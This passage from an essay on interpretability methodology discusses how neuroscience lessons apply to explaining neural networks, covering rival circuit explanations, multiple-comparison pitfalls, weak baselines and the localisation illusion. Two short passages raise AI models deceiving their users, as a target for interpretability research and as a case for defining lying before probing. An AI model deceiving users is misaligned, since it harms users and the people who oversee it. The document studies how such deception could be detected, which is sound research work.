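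Interventions don't always single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each gave every answer correctly with the rest of the network removed. On average, about 536 different sets of logical steps fitted each circuit's activations, making about 45,500 interpretations in total.

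They then started from two algorithms for computing XOR of inputs A and B. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1. They looked for places in the network where these intermediate steps might be computed, and tested each placement by swapping activations between runs. 159 placements passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

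Some of the 85 circuits probably differ by only a connection or two, so the totals exaggerate the disagreement. But the two algorithms are different accounts of how the network reaches its answer, and both scored perfectly.

Larger networks had more rival explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. More than one explanation remained even when the simplest was preferred. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

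All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might not have the same problem. They add that anyone who believes this should show why the problem goes away.

If two explanations of a network always make the same predictions, including about interventions, it may not matter which one an engineer uses. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations, which posit different basic quantities but give the same predictions. But researchers can never test every input, so two explanations that agree on all the tests so far may disagree about an unusual request, which is where a safety researcher most needs the right one.

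### Would neuroscientists recognise the right model?

Neuroscientists choose between models of the brain partly by how well each predicts brain recordings, and the Brain-Score platform ranks models on a leaderboard. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) asked whether such scores would identify the correct model if it were among the candidates. They replaced the brain recordings with the activity of artificial networks whose design they knew, then applied the usual comparisons, including fitted linear mappings like the one in the monkey experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

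The comparisons varied widely in how well they identified the right network, partly because of factors unrelated to the network's design, such as which images the researchers used. The scores were also of limited use for recognising broader features of a design. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the brain is built like the winning model.

Analysts' choices can matter as much as the data. In a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams received the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and tested the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the scans in exactly the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams reported a positive result, and for three others only about 6 per cent did. For the remaining five, 21 to 37 per cent did, so a reader who saw only one team's paper could easily have been misled. The teams' maps of brain activity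 were often similar before the teams decided which results counted as significant, so much of the disagreement arose late in the analysis.

Interpretability researchers could run the same test more cheaply, because every team can download an identical network.

### The salmon in the scanner

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A brain scan divides the head into thousands of small volumes, and researchers test each for activity. If one inactive volume in a thousand passes the test by chance, then testing 8,064 should produce about eight false positives. The researchers found 16 volumes that passed, some of them in the salmon's brain. None passed after they corrected for the number of tests.

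*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper that Méloux co-wrote, argues that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and other tools can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as Heap and colleagues found with features in untrained transformers. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

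Correcting for many tests is not enough if the rival explanation is too easy to rule out. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that such weak comparisons affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in about a decade. Rubinov illustrates the problem with an invented property called "cosmicity", meaning resemblance to the universe. Brains and the universe both contain billions of clustered, interacting elements, so a real brain would easily score higher than a randomly connected network. A fairer test would compare it with simulated brains that share the real brain's known structural features but are otherwise random. If they score as highly, those known features are enough to explain the real brain's cosmicity.

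AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their language units with random units, which was also a weak comparison because the random units may have been much less active. An untrained network is a useful comparison for a claim about what training added, but a claim about a particular feature also needs a comparison with other features of the trained network.

### When tools change fields

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how neuroscience and machine learning are adopting each other's approaches. Neuroscientists increasingly build models to predict brain activity, which used to be more typical of machine learning, while machine-learning researchers use neuroscientists' tools to look for causes inside their networks. The essay argues that attempts to explain these networks face problems already familiar from neuroscience, and that the tools' failures on artificial networks should also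 worry people who use them on brains.

One of its examples is the localisation illusion, in which an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. Makelov and colleagues described a version of this in 2023. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 is 1 if a text is about a city and −1 if it isn't, but no later part of the model uses it. Unit 2 is always 0, though it would affect the output if it were active. The model gets its information about cities by another route.

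Researchers now take one text that isn't about a city, with activations (−1, 0), and one that is, with activations (1, 0). They replace the first text's component along the direction (1, 1) with the second's. The difference between the two states is (2, 0), and its component along (1, 1) is (1, 1), so the new state is (0, 1). Unit 2 is active for the first time, and the output changes. The researchers may conclude that the model uses this direction to tell whether a text is about a city, but it never does so in normal use.

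Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an explanation found in this way can still be useful for predicting and controlling a model. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since an intervention can control a model's behavior even if it works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

The essay overstates the evidence when it calls the complexity barriers "insurmountable". Adolfi and colleagues found useful questions that researchers can answer quickly, and they recommend looking for more. Some of the inherited faults are also easier to detect in artificial networks. Researchers have access to every activation, so they can check whether Unit 2 is ever active on ordinary text, which would be much harder to do for a neuron in a living brain.

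### Explaining the recipe

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording proposed trying to understand a network's architecture, training objective and rule for changing the weights, rather than the trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define all three for a network that learns to recognise objects. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that this short description is easier to understand than the millions of weights the network has after training. By analogy, the brain's rules of development and learning may be easier to understand than the connections and tuning that result.

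In practice, researchers would spend less time on one trained network and more on training many, changing one factor at a time. This helped in the dispute over grid cells, where Schaeffer and colleagues varied the training targets and found that learning to track position was not enough to produce grid-like activity.

This kind of explanation leaves out too much for AI safety. Engineers already know how they built and trained their own models. That knowledge may explain why such models tend to have a certain property, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has learned to deceive its users, or what would make it do so.

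### Borrowing standards as well as tools

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that researchers often stop once they have found a part that affects behaviour. In their example from neuroscience, researchers had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood them better only after working out what steps speech processing might require. Vilas and colleagues suspect that Hase and colleagues' attempt to edit facts was a similar case, and that a step-by-step account of recall might have led to a more accurate description of what the layers do.

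They also warn against working upwards from the smallest parts without a theory. No one can examine everything, so researchers always make assumptions about which parts and behaviours to study, and they can't test assumptions they haven't stated. Under this framework, a paper about a circuit would have to explain it at all three of Marr's levels, and the explanations would have to be consistent with each other. If the proposed algorithm needs a running total, for instance, the network should contain something that can hold one.

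*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Marr's three levels and applies them to research on deception. Researchers would first have to define lying for an AI system and find out when a model does it. They could then ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines the two, before looking for the parts responsible. He, Achterberg and colleagues think that most interpretability research has concentrated on the parts and neglected the definition. This seems right, because a probe trained on a poor definition of deception will detect the wrong thing however accurate it is.

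Hu and colleagues offer five principles for judging what a result establishes. They can be put as instructions to researchers:

1. Treat the choice of unit, feature, circuit or population as a hypothesis, and check whether another level explains the behaviour better.
2. Having found information in a network, change or remove it to see whether later stages use it.
3. Having found a part that matters, state what operation it performs, and predict which later quantities an intervention will change and which it will leave alone.
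4. Disturb several parts in different combinations to learn how they depend on one another.
5. Repeat the work under other conditions and in other networks, keep what stays the same, and reconsider the original choice of level.

All five rest on the same warning, that results depend on how researchers measure them. For example, activation patching can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the input and score the effect. A careful study would therefore report results from several versions of the method.

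The third principle would rule out the most rival explanations, because it requires a prediction on which they differ, such as the value of p in the small XOR network. The fifth can help when the rivals differ mainly in where they place the algorithm. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm in a language model stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the parts that carried it out changed. The fifth principle helps less when the rivals are different algorithms, because researchers who make the same wrong assumption about every network may find the same wrong algorithm in all of them.
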